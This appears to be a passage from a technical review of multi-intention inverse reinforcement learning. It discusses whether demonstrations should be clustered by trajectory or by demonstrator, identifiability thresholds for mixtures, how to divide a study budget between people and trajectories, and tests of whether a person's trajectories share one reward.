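Ramponi and colleagues tested their demonstrator-level method on a grid with puddles in which several agents share a reward. One kind of agent heads for the goal and ignores the puddles. Three other agents avoid the puddles, but one always starts by going up, another always starts by going down, and the third chooses between the two at random. They set the number of types to two and gave each agent between 5 and 100 trajectories. Over 20 runs, their method grouped the agents more accurately than the trajectory-level method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. With 100 trajectories per agent, it took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 93 seconds for the trajectory-level method.

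This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a comparison of the two units, but it does not isolate the effect of the unit. The methods also differ in these respects:

- Ramponi and colleagues use a different likelihood, which needs no model of the environment.
- The agents' moves are continuous, and the researchers had to convert them into a limited set of actions before they could run the other method.
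- Ramponi and colleagues require the reward weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, which rules out many rewards that the other method allows.

Any of these differences could account for some of the gap in accuracy. Ramponi and colleagues also don't explain how they turned the other method's trajectory labels into a score for agents. A majority vote over each agent's labels would ignore most stray labels, whereas scoring every trajectory separately would count each one as an error.

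None of these studies compares labeling trajectories with labeling demonstrators while keeping the likelihood, features, reward prior and sampler the same. Their results therefore can't show how many types are added or removed on a given data set by making all of a demonstrator's trajectories share a label, or how much more accurate this makes the labels.

Ramponi and colleagues show why grouping people can help with learning the reward. Their method could not recover the correct weights from the trajectories of the agent who always goes up, but it could when they pooled these with the trajectories of the agent who always goes down. A likely explanation is that several rewards are compatible with going up, but fewer are compatible with both routes. The benefit comes from combining different people with the same reward. Extra trajectories from the first agent would show the same route more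 precisely and might not help in the same way.

Their study of 14 Twitter accounts has no known correct grouping to compare the result with. They set the number of types to three, and the method put 4, 6 and 4 accounts into them. The learned rewards have three weights, for the popularity of a reposted message, the number of recent reposts and the time since the last one. In that order, the weights were 0.56, 0.00 and 0.44 for the first group; 0.16, 0.19 and 0.65 for the second; and 0.78, 0.03 and 0.19 for the third. The third group consisted of a bot, a company and two human resources managers, so its emphasis on popularity makes sense. But because the researchers chose the number of types and gave each account one label, the result is not evidence about how many types there are or whether any account changed its aims.

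### When one reward produces two behaviours

The agent who goes up or down at random would be a problem for a method that groups trajectories by how they look. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents such a method. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector, and is trained to place two slightly altered versions of the same trajectory close together and different trajectories further apart. The method clusters the vectors, then learns a reward for each cluster.

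The method needs neither a preset K nor a concentration parameter. It links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in a network. If the network falls into separate pieces, each piece is a cluster. Otherwise, the Leiden algorithm looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Mone and colleagues choose the settings that give the most stable clusters.

Mone and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 100 trajectories from each of several trained policies. Its clusters exactly matched the six policies for a robot arm that pushes a cylinder, the three for a hopping robot and the three for a running robot. For another robot arm, which reaches for one of six targets, it found twelve clusters. Each policy reached its target in two ways, with the elbow bent up or down, and each way had its own cluster. If each policy counts as a demonstrator, the method split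 each of the six demonstrators between two clusters.

This pattern cannot be identified from the agreement score alone. The clustering scored 0.63 on the adjusted Rand index, almost exactly the score from halving each of six equal groups with no other mistakes. The Dirichlet process labels for the Mario Bros. players also score 0.63, but there the method split only two of the four players and mixed one player's trajectory with another's. A study of split people should therefore report how many people are split as well as an overall score.

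The twelve clusters that Mone and colleagues found are too many as a count of reward types, because the true reward depends on how close the fingertip is to the target, regardless of the elbow. The learned rewards support this reading. The separate rewards were on average 0.71 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The distance fell to 0.54 when Mone and colleagues combined the two rewards for each target by taking whichever was higher. They regard the twelve clusters as a discovery about the data, and they may be right for controlling a robot, since an operator can now choose the position of the elbow.

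The count also depends on how the method represents a trajectory. The same network clustering scored 0.00, no better than chance, when applied to the raw trajectories of the reaching arm. The count can also change when new data arrive. In another test, Mone and colleagues left out one of the three policies for the hopping, running and walking robots, then retrained the network with it included. After retraining, the method found too many clusters for all three robots, and for the walking robot it split the new policy's trajectories into one large and one small cluster.

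## How many trajectories each person must supply

Choi and Kim's Mario Bros. players supplied three trajectories each. With enough players, three each would be enough in principle to work out how each of two types plays and how common each type is, but could still be too few to tell which type a particular player belongs to. A clinic that treats patients by type must be confident about most patients' types, so it needs a larger n (the number of trajectories per person) than an analyst who only wants to describe the population.

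### Finding the types in a population

Suppose the analyst records one yes-or-no fact about each trajectory, such as whether the driver turned left at the first junction. A driver of type k turns left with probability pₖ, independently on each trajectory. With K types, the model has 2K − 1 unknowns: the K probabilities and K − 1 of the shares of drivers belonging to each type, since the shares add up to one.

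Each driver's record then reduces to a count of left turns between 0 and n. Even with infinitely many drivers, the analyst would learn only how often each count occurs. That information is equivalent to n numbers, the moments

Mⱼ = Σₖ ρₖ pₖʲ, for j = 1, …, n

where Mⱼ is the probability that a random driver turns left on all of j trajectories. With n equations for 2K − 1 unknowns, n has to be at least 2K − 1. Two types therefore require three trajectories per person.

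These two populations show what goes wrong with only two:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Half turn left with probability 0.7, half with 0.3 | 80 per cent turn left with probability 0.4, 20 per cent with 0.9 |
| M₁ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| M₂ | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| M₃ | 0.185 | 0.197 |

In both populations, 29 per cent of drivers turn left twice in two trajectories, 42 per cent once and 29 per cent never. Recording a third trajectory from each driver can separate A from B, but recruiting more drivers with only two trajectories each can't.

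Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that the same threshold holds for any kind of data. They study observations that come in groups, with each group drawn independently from a single mixture component. Here each group is one person's trajectories. With no assumption about how the types behave, 2K − 1 trajectories per person are enough to identify K types. For every K, some population of K types cannot be identified from 2K − 2 trajectories per person.

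The proof compares the probabilities that different types give to a whole record of n trajectories. For any n + 1 different types, these distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. If two different populations of at most K types produced the same distribution of records, at most 2K of these distributions would satisfy a linear relation. That is impossible when n = 2K − 1. When n = 2K − 2 and the data are yes-or-no, the distributions lie in a space of only 2K − 1 dimensions, so any 2K of them must satisfy a linear relation. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different populations with the same distribution of records.

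In this theorem, "identify" means that no other population with K or fewer types produces the same records. A Dirichlet process mixture doesn't limit the number of types, so it also considers populations with more than K. For example, a population in which 12.5 per cent of drivers turn left with probability 0.1, 75 per cent with 0.5 and 12.5 per cent with 0.9 has the same first three moments as population A. Three trajectories per driver therefore can't show whether there are two types or three. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) lists a stronger result that covers this case, that 2K trajectories per person rule out every other finite mixture. An analyst inferring the number of types should therefore plan on four trajectories per person, not three, for two types.

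Meeting the threshold exactly is also very inefficient. With three trajectories each, a driver from population A raises the log-likelihood of A relative to B by only about 0.005 on average. Reaching an expected advantage of 3, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, would take about 600 drivers. It would take about 87 drivers with five trajectories each, or 16 with ten. Going from three trajectories per driver to ten therefore reduces the total number needed from about 1,800 to 160.

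### Why a reward model can need fewer

A whole trajectory usually contains much more than one yes-or-no fact. If the types' distributions over trajectories are linearly independent, three trajectories per person are enough to identify the types, however many there are, and four also rule out populations with more types. Vandermeulen and Scott's original threshold is for the worst case, and *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) calls it "probably pessimistic" in practice.

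Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher connect the two results. If every set of q types is linearly independent, then K types require

n ≥ (2K − 1)/(q − 1)

and no smaller number works in general. Any two different types are linearly independent, so q is at least 2, which gives the original 2K − 1. If all K types are independent, the formula rounds up to three.

For example, suppose there are ten types and each trajectory contains five left-or-right choices at similar junctions. Any six types with different probabilities of turning left are linearly independent, so q = 6 and the requirement is 19/5, which rounds up to four trajectories. If the analyst recorded only one choice per trajectory, the requirement would be 19 trajectories. The total number of choices is therefore nearly the same, 20 in the first case and 19 in the second.

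That calculation still treats each trajectory as a single outcome with no known structure. If an analyst assumes that the five choices are independent and have the same probability of turning left, the choices count as five observations of one person. A single trajectory then identifies up to three types, because 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Wei and Nguyen (2021), in *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models*, note more generally that 2K − 1 is only an upper bound when the component distributions have a known parametric form. A softmax policy with a linear reward has such a form, with a few weights determining the choice probabilities in every state, so a trajectory with H decisions can provide far more than one equation.

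Fewer trajectories would also be enough if the components were jointly irreducible, but they are not here. Ritchie and colleagues use the result that two observations per group are enough under this condition, which holds, for instance, if each type sometimes does something that no other type ever does. Softmax policies give every action some probability, so in a finite problem with fixed-length trajectories, we can subtract a small multiple of one type's distribution from another's and rescale the remainder into a valid distribution. Joint irreducibility requires that this be impossible.

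### Counting decisions instead of trajectories

Economists have studied the same problem for panels, in which each person makes one choice per period. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, allow each type to have any choice probability in each state. In their simplest case, three periods are enough. The main conditions are:

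- A person's choice depends on the present state but not directly on the previous choice.
- The state changes according to the same rule for every type, and any state can follow any other in one step.
- There are at least K − 1 states in which the types' choice probabilities differ in sufficiently distinct ways.
- The probability of some combination of first state and first action differs between all the types. Otherwise the method takes four periods.

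Three periods can be enough because people pass through different sequences of states, and each sequence adds restrictions on the same unknowns. With two actions, 64 states and three types, three periods give at least 45,760 restrictions on 575 unknowns. If the state never changes, the requirement returns to 2K − 1 periods.

Each period in these panels is one decision, so a trajectory of ten decisions is a ten-period panel and may meet the length condition by itself. In IRL the environment usually follows the same rule for everyone, as the simple case requires. But in a grid world an agent can only move to neighbouring cells, so the condition that any state can follow any other fails.

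When the rule for state changes also differs between types, Kasahara and Shimotsu require six periods. They hold the state and action fixed in alternate periods, which makes the observations in between independent given the type, and then repeat the argument for each possible fixed value. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, point out a gap in the version published in 2009. Type labels are arbitrary, so each repetition may number the types differently. The argument can recover how two types behave in each of two states without showing which behaviour in state 1 belongs to the same type as which behaviour in state 2. An analysis of reward types needs this information because a reward has to explain a person's behaviour in all states together.

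Higgins and Jochmans use longer routes between states to match the labels, and need only four consecutive observations, or 3 + p if each observation depends on the previous p. Their method suits grid worlds better because it works even when some states are more than one step apart. However, the types must differ in what they do next after every state. This condition fails if two types behave identically in part of the grid, though longer records weaken it.

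Their simulation also shows how much uncertainty remains at the minimum length. They generated four binary observations for each of 500 people, drawn from two types whose transition probabilities differed greatly, such as 0.8 against 0.2. The first type's true share was 0.40, and the estimates of that share had a standard deviation of 0.068. Records that short from only 20 people would provide very little information about the shares.

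### What further trajectories add

Even if one long trajectory can identify the types, the number of trajectories can still matter, not just the number of decisions, because a trajectory tends to stay in one part of the environment. Repeating it from the same starting state mostly shows the same decisions again. Kasahara and Shimotsu's result suggests that variety in the states helps more than repetition, but applying it to starting states in IRL is an inference because their theorem isn't about them.

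Suppose two types of taxi driver behave differently only near the airport, and a shift that starts in the city centre reaches the airport one time in twenty. Ten such shifts have a 60 per cent chance of never reaching it, which would leave no evidence of the driver's type. Starting a single shift at the airport would remove that risk. Where shifts start also matters for learning the rewards, since several rewards may explain the choices near one starting point but disagree elsewhere.

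New starting states can't reveal a preference for something the environment lacks, such as the blue objects missing from Katupilla and Lakshminath's default grid. In that case the experimenter has to change the environment.

Separate trajectories also help because a new start breaks the dependence between successive states. An agent who wanders into a corner may make many decisions there, and those decisions provide less information than the same number spread over several starts.

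### Assigning people to types

Finding the types requires enough trajectories from the population as a whole, but assigning a person to a type depends on that person's own trajectories. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (Lee, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which every trajectory is a separate unit. Each trajectory comes from one of K unknown Markov chains, and the task is to group the trajectories by chain.

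The difficulty of telling types apart depends on how different the two most similar types are. Let d be the average amount by which one step raises the log-likelihood of the true type relative to the other, with each state weighted by how often the true type visits it. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence per step. A state contributes little to d if the types behave similarly there or the true type rarely visits it. For the types that go left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, d is about 0.34.

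Lee and colleagues prove that the number of errors can stay bounded as the data set grows only if H · d grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trajectories. The logarithm arises because the chance of misassigning a trajectory falls exponentially with its length, while each extra trajectory adds another chance of error. Multiplying the number of trajectories by ten therefore requires adding only a fixed amount to each one's length.

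For trajectory-level clustering, the condition is that H · d keeps up with log(Nn). Recording more trajectories per person makes it harder to label all of them correctly, because n raises the number of labels without lengthening any trajectory. Tying reverses the effect of n. A person's trajectories together contain nH decisions, and only N people need labels, so the condition becomes

n · H · d must grow at least like log N

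This is an inference from the theorem, and it assumes that a person's trajectories are independent given their type. It also takes d to be the average divergence between the types' choices of action, since the environment responds to everyone in the same way.

The earlier example of two known, equally common types, with five decisions per trajectory, shows the size of the effect. Tying assigns each person by the majority of all 5n decisions:

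| Trajectories per person, n | Decisions | Chance of assigning a person wrongly | Chance that all of 20 people are right | Chance that all of 200 people are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16.3% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 5.0% | 36% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5 | 25 | 1.7% | 70% | 3% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.17% | 97% | 72% |

For 200 people, raising n to 15 restores the chance to 97 per cent, so a tenfold increase in the number of people requires about five more trajectories from each. Under trajectory-level clustering, the error per trajectory would stay at 16.3 per cent for every n, and with ten trajectories each, 83 per cent of people would be split between clusters.

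These are best-case figures, because a real analysis has to estimate the types as well. Lee and colleagues' algorithm comes close to their lower bound, but its guarantee requires H to grow with the square of the number of states, among other conditions. For a grid of 64 cells, that means more than 4,000 steps, before logarithms and constants. Much of this requirement comes from estimating a separate probability for every transition. A reward model with a few weights should need fewer steps, but their theorem doesn't quantify the difference.

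*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives a different sufficient condition. Up to logarithms and constants, its method labels every trajectory correctly if there are K²S trajectories, each of length K^(3/2) · t_mix. K is the number of types, S is the number of states, and t_mix is the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for a chain's state to become nearly independent of where it started. The required length no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. With three types and 64 states, K²S is 576.

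The constants in that condition can be enormous. As Lee and colleagues restate it, halving the difference between the types' transition probabilities multiplies the required length by 64 and the required number of trajectories by 256. The condition also fits IRL poorly. Kausik and colleagues assume that some action in some state leads to different next states for different types. This assumption fails when people with different rewards share one environment, because the same action has the same consequences for all of them. An analyst could instead ignore the actions and treat the sequence of states as a Markov chain, since people who choose differently also move differently. Even then, an episode that ends when the agent reaches a goal may be shorter than the mixing time.

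### How well the rates hold up on real records

Miles and Webber (2024), in *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains*, prove a lower bound on the error for trajectories of any length. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, the bound is a quarter of exp(−H · d). This is 4.6 per cent for one trajectory, while the actual error is 16.3 per cent. For ten tied trajectories, the bound is about one in 90 million, while the actual error is one in 600. The bound can therefore rule out a design, but a low value is no evidence that the design is adequate.

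Miles and Webber derive a rule of thumb from the same result that doubling the length of a trajectory squares the error rate, so one in ten becomes one in a hundred. The rule is too optimistic in the example, where going from five trajectories to ten should reduce the error from 1.7 per cent to 0.03 per cent but only reduces it to 0.17 per cent.

The rule is less accurate for people. Miles and Webber took the listening histories of the ten most active users of the music service Last.fm in 2007, recorded as sequences of genres, and cut each history into 75 segments. They tried to sort the segments by user, allowing the algorithm at most ten clusters. It assigned 45 per cent of segments to the wrong user when segments were 100 steps long, and 30 per cent when they were 250 steps long. The rule predicts 14 per cent for the longer segments.

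Most of the remaining errors involved four users with similar tastes. These errors matter for identifying individuals but might not matter for finding types, since an analyst could reasonably put all four users in the same type. People's tastes may also have changed during the year. If so, a longer segment would add less evidence than the theory assumes. In either case, an analyst shouldn't use a formula to extrapolate from short records to long ones when a pilot study could measure the improvement directly.

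Adding other people's trajectories improves assignment only up to a point. In the simulations by Miles and Webber, accuracy rose with the number of trajectories up to a ceiling that depended on trajectory length. More data eventually give accurate estimates of the types, but they add no further information about a particular short record.

### Dividing a budget between people and trajectories

If a study can collect 200 trajectories, it could record 20 people ten times each or 200 people once each. Wei and Nguyen show how this choice affects estimates in a mixture with a known number of types, where each sequence of independent observations comes from one type. Under their conditions, which include a minimum sequence length, the error in the types' parameters shrinks roughly like 1/√(total number of observations), but the error in the types' shares shrinks only like 1/√(number of sequences).

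In a tied IRL model, each person is a sequence and each trajectory is an observation. Estimates of the types' rewards therefore improve with both the number of people, N, and the number of trajectories per person, n, but once n is large enough, estimates of how common the types are improve only with N. Even if 20 people were assigned to types without error, the standard error of a 50 per cent share would be 11 percentage points, and a thousand more trajectories from the same people would not reduce it.

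For the 0.7 and 0.3 types, the possible designs with about 200 trajectories compare as follows:

| Design | People assigned wrongly, on average | Standard error of a type's share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 1 trajectory each | 33 | 4.9 points |
| 66 people, 3 trajectories each | 3.3 | 6.7 points |
| 40 people, 5 trajectories each | 0.7 | 8.1 points |
| 20 people, 10 trajectories each | 0.03 | 11.2 points |

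The first design looks best for estimating the shares, partly because the table covers only the case where the analyst already knows both types. If the types are unknown, they are hard to find from one short trajectory per person.

The table also assumes that a new person costs no more than another trajectory from someone already in the study, but recruiting is often more expensive. If recruiting a person costs as much as c trajectories and the budget is worth B trajectories, the study can afford N = B/(c + n) people with n trajectories each. With B = 600 and c = 10, it can afford 54 people with one trajectory each (standard error of the share 9.5 points), 46 with three (8.0), 40 with five (8.1) or 30 with ten (9.1). Three trajectories give the smallest standard error, but five are almost as good and cut the assignment error by about two thirds, so five is the better design for most purposes.

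A study can set N and n in this order:

1. **Choose the smallest difference between types that matters.** Write down two reward functions that differ by that much. A taxi firm might take two drivers who value ten minutes of saved time differently enough to need different route planners. Types that are closer than this can merge without harm.

2. **Choose the starting states.** Simulate trajectories from the first reward, w₁, and average log[P(τ | w₁)/P(τ | w₂)] for each possible start. Then do the same with the rewards exchanged. Starts with a high average separate the types best. Keep a variety of them, because the true rewards may differ in ways that the two chosen rewards don't.

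3. **Find the smallest n that assigns people well enough.** From the same simulations, estimate b, the average of √[P(τ | w₂)/P(τ | w₁)] over trajectories from w₁. With K known types, if b is the value for the most similar pair, the chance of assigning a person wrongly is at most (K − 1)/2 · bⁿ. For the 0.7 and 0.3 types b is 0.65, so an error below 1 per cent requires at most nine trajectories. An exact calculation gives seven. If only the population matters, this step can allow a much larger error.

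4. **Check n against the identification results.** Four trajectories per person is a sensible minimum when the number of types is unknown and trajectories are informative enough for the types to be linearly independent. Fewer can work if the analyst trusts the softmax model to describe the decisions within a trajectory. If each trajectory yields little more than a yes or no, plan on 2K, using the largest K that seems plausible.

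5. **Spend the rest on people, and check that N is large enough for rare types.** A type that contains one person is hard to tell from a personal quirk. If a type makes up 5 per cent of the population, there is a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 20 people includes at most one member of it. With 100 people, the chance is 4 per cent.

6. **Simulate the whole study before collecting the data.** Generate N people with n trajectories each, run the sampler with the intended priors, and count the types and wrong assignments. Repeat this with small differences between people of the same type. If the tied model breaks up these groups at the planned n, the money is better spent on more people than on longer records.

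7. **Run a pilot with a few people and more trajectories than the plan calls for.** Assign each person using the first two trajectories, then the first four, and so on, and see when the assignments stop changing. If they settle much later than in the simulation, the types are probably more alike than the plan assumed, or the people are less consistent.

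## Testing whether one person's trajectories share a reward

If people's assignments are slow to settle in a pilot, their types may be hard to tell apart, or the people may be switching between types. Four checks help to distinguish these cases, and they work equally well on a finished data set if the analyst knows who produced each trajectory. They can show whether one reward per person describes the records well enough, but they can't prove that someone has a single reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

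### How often a person's labels agree

The first check starts from a trajectory-level clustering and measures the share of same-person trajectory pairs whose labels match. Repeating the measurement after shuffling the names among the trajectories, with the labels fixed, gives a baseline. The average over many shuffles is the agreement to expect if the labels were unrelated to who produced each trajectory.

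In Choi and Kim's Mario Bros. experiment, the Dirichlet process mixture gave matching labels to 8 of the 12 same-player pairs of trajectories, or 67 per cent. Shuffling the trajectories among players at random would reduce this to 17 per cent on average. Twelve trajectories can form four groups of three in 15,400 ways, and only eight of these keep as many matching pairs together as the real grouping does. So the players clearly differed. But two of the four had trajectories with different labels, and shuffling can't show whether those players changed their aims or the method mislabelled their trajectories.

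For that, the analyst needs to know how often the labels of consistent people would agree, given the error rate. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, five decisions give the right label 83.7 per cent of the time. Two trajectories by a person who never changes match if both labels are right or both are wrong, which has probability

0.837² + 0.163² ≈ 0.73

compared with 0.5 after shuffling. An agreement of 0.73 is therefore no sign of switching, even though more than a quarter of the pairs disagree. This figure assumes that each trajectory gets its most probable label. With labels from a single sweep of the sampler it would be 0.63, so the benchmark must use the same labelling rule as the data.

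With real data, the benchmark has to come from simulation. Each person is given a single reward, which is used to generate trajectories with the same starting states and lengths as their real ones. The agreement is computed after clustering the simulated trajectories from scratch, because a new fit produces its own spurious types, which also lower agreement. Each person's reward should be the one from the trajectory-level fit that best explains all of their trajectories. A tied fit may give people who switch rewards a blended type, whose simulated trajectories are hard to label. The benchmark would then be too low, and the test could miss the switching.

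Averaging agreement over everyone can also hide a minority whose trajectories don't share a reward. Suppose there are 20 people with ten trajectories each, and a tenth of the people follow their main type on eight trajectories and the other type on two. Agreement for that tenth is about 0.57, but the average over everyone falls only from 0.73 to 0.71. The standard error is about 0.04, so this drop would go unnoticed.

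High agreement can also mislead. If each driver works in one part of the city and the labels partly reflect the roads there, a driver's labels will match on every shift, regardless of what the driver wants. Shuffling drivers' names only among shifts that start in the same area reduces this problem.

### One reward or several for each person

The second check drops the labels and compares two explanations of each person's records. One is a single reward for all the trajectories. The other is a separate reward for each, drawn from a common prior, as in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model. The marginal likelihood of each explanation is the probability of the records averaged over the rewards that the prior allows:

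One reward: ∫ G₀(w) ∏ⱼ P(τᵢⱼ | w) dw

Separate rewards: ∏ⱼ ∫ G₀(w) P(τᵢⱼ | w) dw

Suppose we put a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the probability of taking the toll road. If Ines takes it at nine of ten junctions on each of four shifts, the records favour one shared reward over separate rewards by 39 to 1. If Lena takes it at nine of ten junctions on Monday and one of ten on Tuesday, the records favour separate rewards by 321 to 1. Unlike the first check, this one gives a result for each person.

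Often some of a person's trajectories share a reward and others do not. Suppose a driver takes the toll road at nine junctions on each of nine shifts and at one junction on a tenth. One reward for the nine similar shifts and another for the odd one beats ten separate rewards by about 37,000 to 1. Separate rewards in turn beat a single reward by 12 to 1, so comparing only those two options might wrongly suggest that the driver wants something different every day. A small Dirichlet process mixture on each person's own trajectories is therefore worth running, because it also allows every grouping in between.

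The result also depends heavily on the prior. With four trajectories and five reward weights, separate rewards require twenty weights and a shared reward requires five. If each trajectory is long enough to determine its weights, making the prior ten times wider in every dimension multiplies the odds of a single reward by 10¹⁵. A vague prior can therefore make almost anyone look consistent. Using the fitted types and their shares in place of G₀ avoids most of this problem. The test then compares the person's contributions to the demonstrator-level and trajectory-level likelihoods. The types should come from a fit that leaves the person out, since otherwise the same records are used both to fit the types and to test the person.

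A change in carefulness can look like a change in reward. If η falls when Ines is tired, the separate-rewards model will fit her tired shifts better even though her priorities haven't changed. Comparing the directions of the weight vectors, or letting η vary between trajectories, helps identify such cases.

A similar test works on a whole population. Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018) simulated 2,000 car buyers who each made eight choices in *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*. They compared a model in which tastes vary only between people with one in which two of the tastes also vary between a person's choices. The test correctly found no evidence of variation within a person when the simulation had none (p = 0.615). It detected variation within a person that was half as large as the variation between people (p = 0.022), but the log-likelihood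 rose by only 4.8 over 16,000 choices, so a small study would probably miss variation of that size.

Becker and colleagues also report a false positive (p = 0.048) from a separate test on one taste parameter in the data without variation within people. The sampler's estimate of that parameter had not converged after 400,000 iterations, so analysts should check that the chains have converged before interpreting a significant result.

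### Predicting a trajectory left out of the fit

For the third check, remove one trajectory from each person, refit both models to the rest, and compare the probabilities they give to the missing trajectories. The trajectory-level model makes the same forecast for everyone who starts in the same state, while the tied model first weights the types by how well they explain the person's other trajectories:

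rᵢₖ ∝ ρₖ ∏ⱼ P(τᵢⱼ | wₖ)

P(missing trajectory) = Σₖ rᵢₖ P(missing trajectory | wₖ)

In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, suppose nine other trajectories have made a consistent person's type almost certain. The tied model then gains about 0.31 in log-probability per left-out trajectory. The gains vary widely between people, so with 20 people the average would be only about 2.4 standard errors above zero. Leaving out each trajectory in turn gives a less variable estimate but requires more fits.

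To test whether one person's trajectories share a reward, the analyst should leave out individual trajectories rather than whole people. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) distinguishes leaving out one observation, which tests predictions for groups already in the data, from leaving out a whole group, which tests predictions for new groups. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) also recommends matching what is left out to the intended prediction. For a single trajectory by a new driver, both models have to rely on each cluster's share of the population, so the score provides little evidence about whether each driver's trajectories share a reward.

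Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, show how much this matters. One of their data sets has 11,346 trips by 400 people choosing among six modes of travel, and the other has six vaccine choices by each of 2,147 people. On the trips, a model with three latent classes of people fitted much better than one that gave everyone the same tastes (log-likelihoods of −3,019 and −3,789). But for people outside the sample, models without unobserved differences in taste predicted better in both data sets. The mixture models predicted substantially better only for new choices by people already in the sample, and only when the forecast used those people's earlier choices, as the formula for rᵢₖ does.

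Their score is the average probability that a model gives to the chosen option, which rewards overconfidence. If someone takes the car 70 per cent of the time, a forecast of 100 per cent scores better on average than a forecast of 70. Mixture models average over classes and so tend to make less extreme forecasts for new people, which may partly explain the mixtures' poor scores. Using the logarithm of the probability avoids this problem. Mixtures may also do better on long trajectories than on single choices, because a new driver's first few decisions provide evidence about the rest.

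Hess and van Cranenburgh also tried models that draw new tastes for every choice, which is equivalent to trajectory-level clustering with H = 1. These models barely improved on one without mixing and had trouble converging. This favours the person as the unit in their data, but a single choice contains too little information to test trajectory-level clustering well.

Leaving out whole people can still test consistency if the analyst scores all of a new person's trajectories jointly, because only the tied model predicts that they will resemble one another. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) gives the joint score for an omitted group. But each group yields only one score, as *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) points out, so 20 people provide 20 scores no matter how many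 trajectories they supplied.

The tied model can win even when people sometimes switch types. Suppose half the people mainly follow type 1 and the other half type 2, but each follows the other type on one trajectory in ten. If the tied model is certain of everyone's main type, it still wins by about 0.14 per missing trajectory. It loses only when people depart from their main type on more than about 18 per cent of trajectories. With longer trajectories, it can lose at a much lower rate of switching, because a single confident mistake greatly reduces its score. Looking at the scores person by person shows whether a few trajectories decide the result.

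The result also depends on which trajectory is left out. The vaccine study left out the last choice, which had different fees and waiting times from the earlier tasks. A poor score there could reflect the new conditions instead of a change in taste. Leaving out the last trajectory makes sense for forecasting, but leaving out one at random is better for testing consistency.

This check is also unsuitable for counting types. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) applied their method to recordings of a robot arm. The held-out log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six, but they chose four because the additional ones captured brief gripper adjustments.

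### What the changes follow

The fourth check is to find out why one person's trajectories have different labels. For each such person, the analyst compares the labels with the order of the trajectories, their starting states, any instructions, and anything else in the log. If Tom's labels depend on whether he has a passenger, the state should include that information. If they depend on an experimenter's instructions, the unit of clustering should be a pair of person and instruction.

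Circumstances can also prevent people from acting on a preference. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) sorts 20 drivers into mild, normal and dynamic groups and finds a large overlap between them, partly because traffic does not always allow an aggressive driver to drive aggressively. If the log omits traffic, that driver will seem calm on some days. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) addresses this by grouping driving segments by driving conditions before fitting reward weights.

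A change over time is harder to interpret, because people learn. A new taxi driver may use the back streets for a month, then discover that the toll road is faster. The labels would switch once and stay switched, though the driver wanted to save time all along. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli study such an agent in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, where the policy changes during learning but the reward stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also recovers a single reward from a learner, using a small number of trajectories from different stages of learning. Learning is the more plausible explanation if early behaviour looks like a clumsy version of later behaviour, while a switch between two equally skilful ways of driving looks more like a change of aims.

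Searching for patterns also turns up accidental ones. Suppose each of 20 people has ten trajectories, three of them with an unusual label. For any one person, the chance that all three fall at the very start or the very end is 1 in 60. For at least one of the 20, it is 29 per cent. The analyst should therefore choose the variables in advance, or shuffle the labels within each person to see how often equally striking patterns arise by chance. Finding no pattern doesn't rule out real switching, since the log may not contain its cause.

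### Giving each person their own mix of types

If people differ from one another but also switch, neither unit is right. A natural compromise keeps the types of episode and gives each person their own proportions over them. Let θᵢₖ be the probability that demonstrator i follows type k on a given trajectory. The proportions vary around the population shares ρ according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares, and a number κ sets how closely people resemble the population. The likelihood is

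L = ∏ᵢ ∫ [ ∏ⱼ Σₖ θᵢₖ P(τᵢⱼ | wₖ) ] Dirichlet(θᵢ | κρ₁, …, κρ_K) dθᵢ

As κ grows, each person's proportions approach ρ, and the formula approaches the trajectory-level likelihood. As κ approaches 0, each person's proportions concentrate on one type, which is type k with probability ρₖ, and the formula approaches the demonstrator-level likelihood.

For a person with two trajectories, the integral has a simple form:

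[κ/(κ + 1)] × trajectory-level likelihood + [1/(κ + 1)] × demonstrator-level likelihood

Under the Dirichlet distribution, a person's two trajectories have different types k and l with probability κρₖρₗ/(κ + 1), and both have type k with probability ρₖ(κρₖ + 1)/(κ + 1). With two equally common types and κ = 1, a person's trajectories share a type 75 per cent of the time. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, that rate would lower the label agreement in the first check from 0.73 to 0.61. With three or more trajectories, the likelihood is no longer a simple average, because it also includes cases where some trajectories share a type and others don't.

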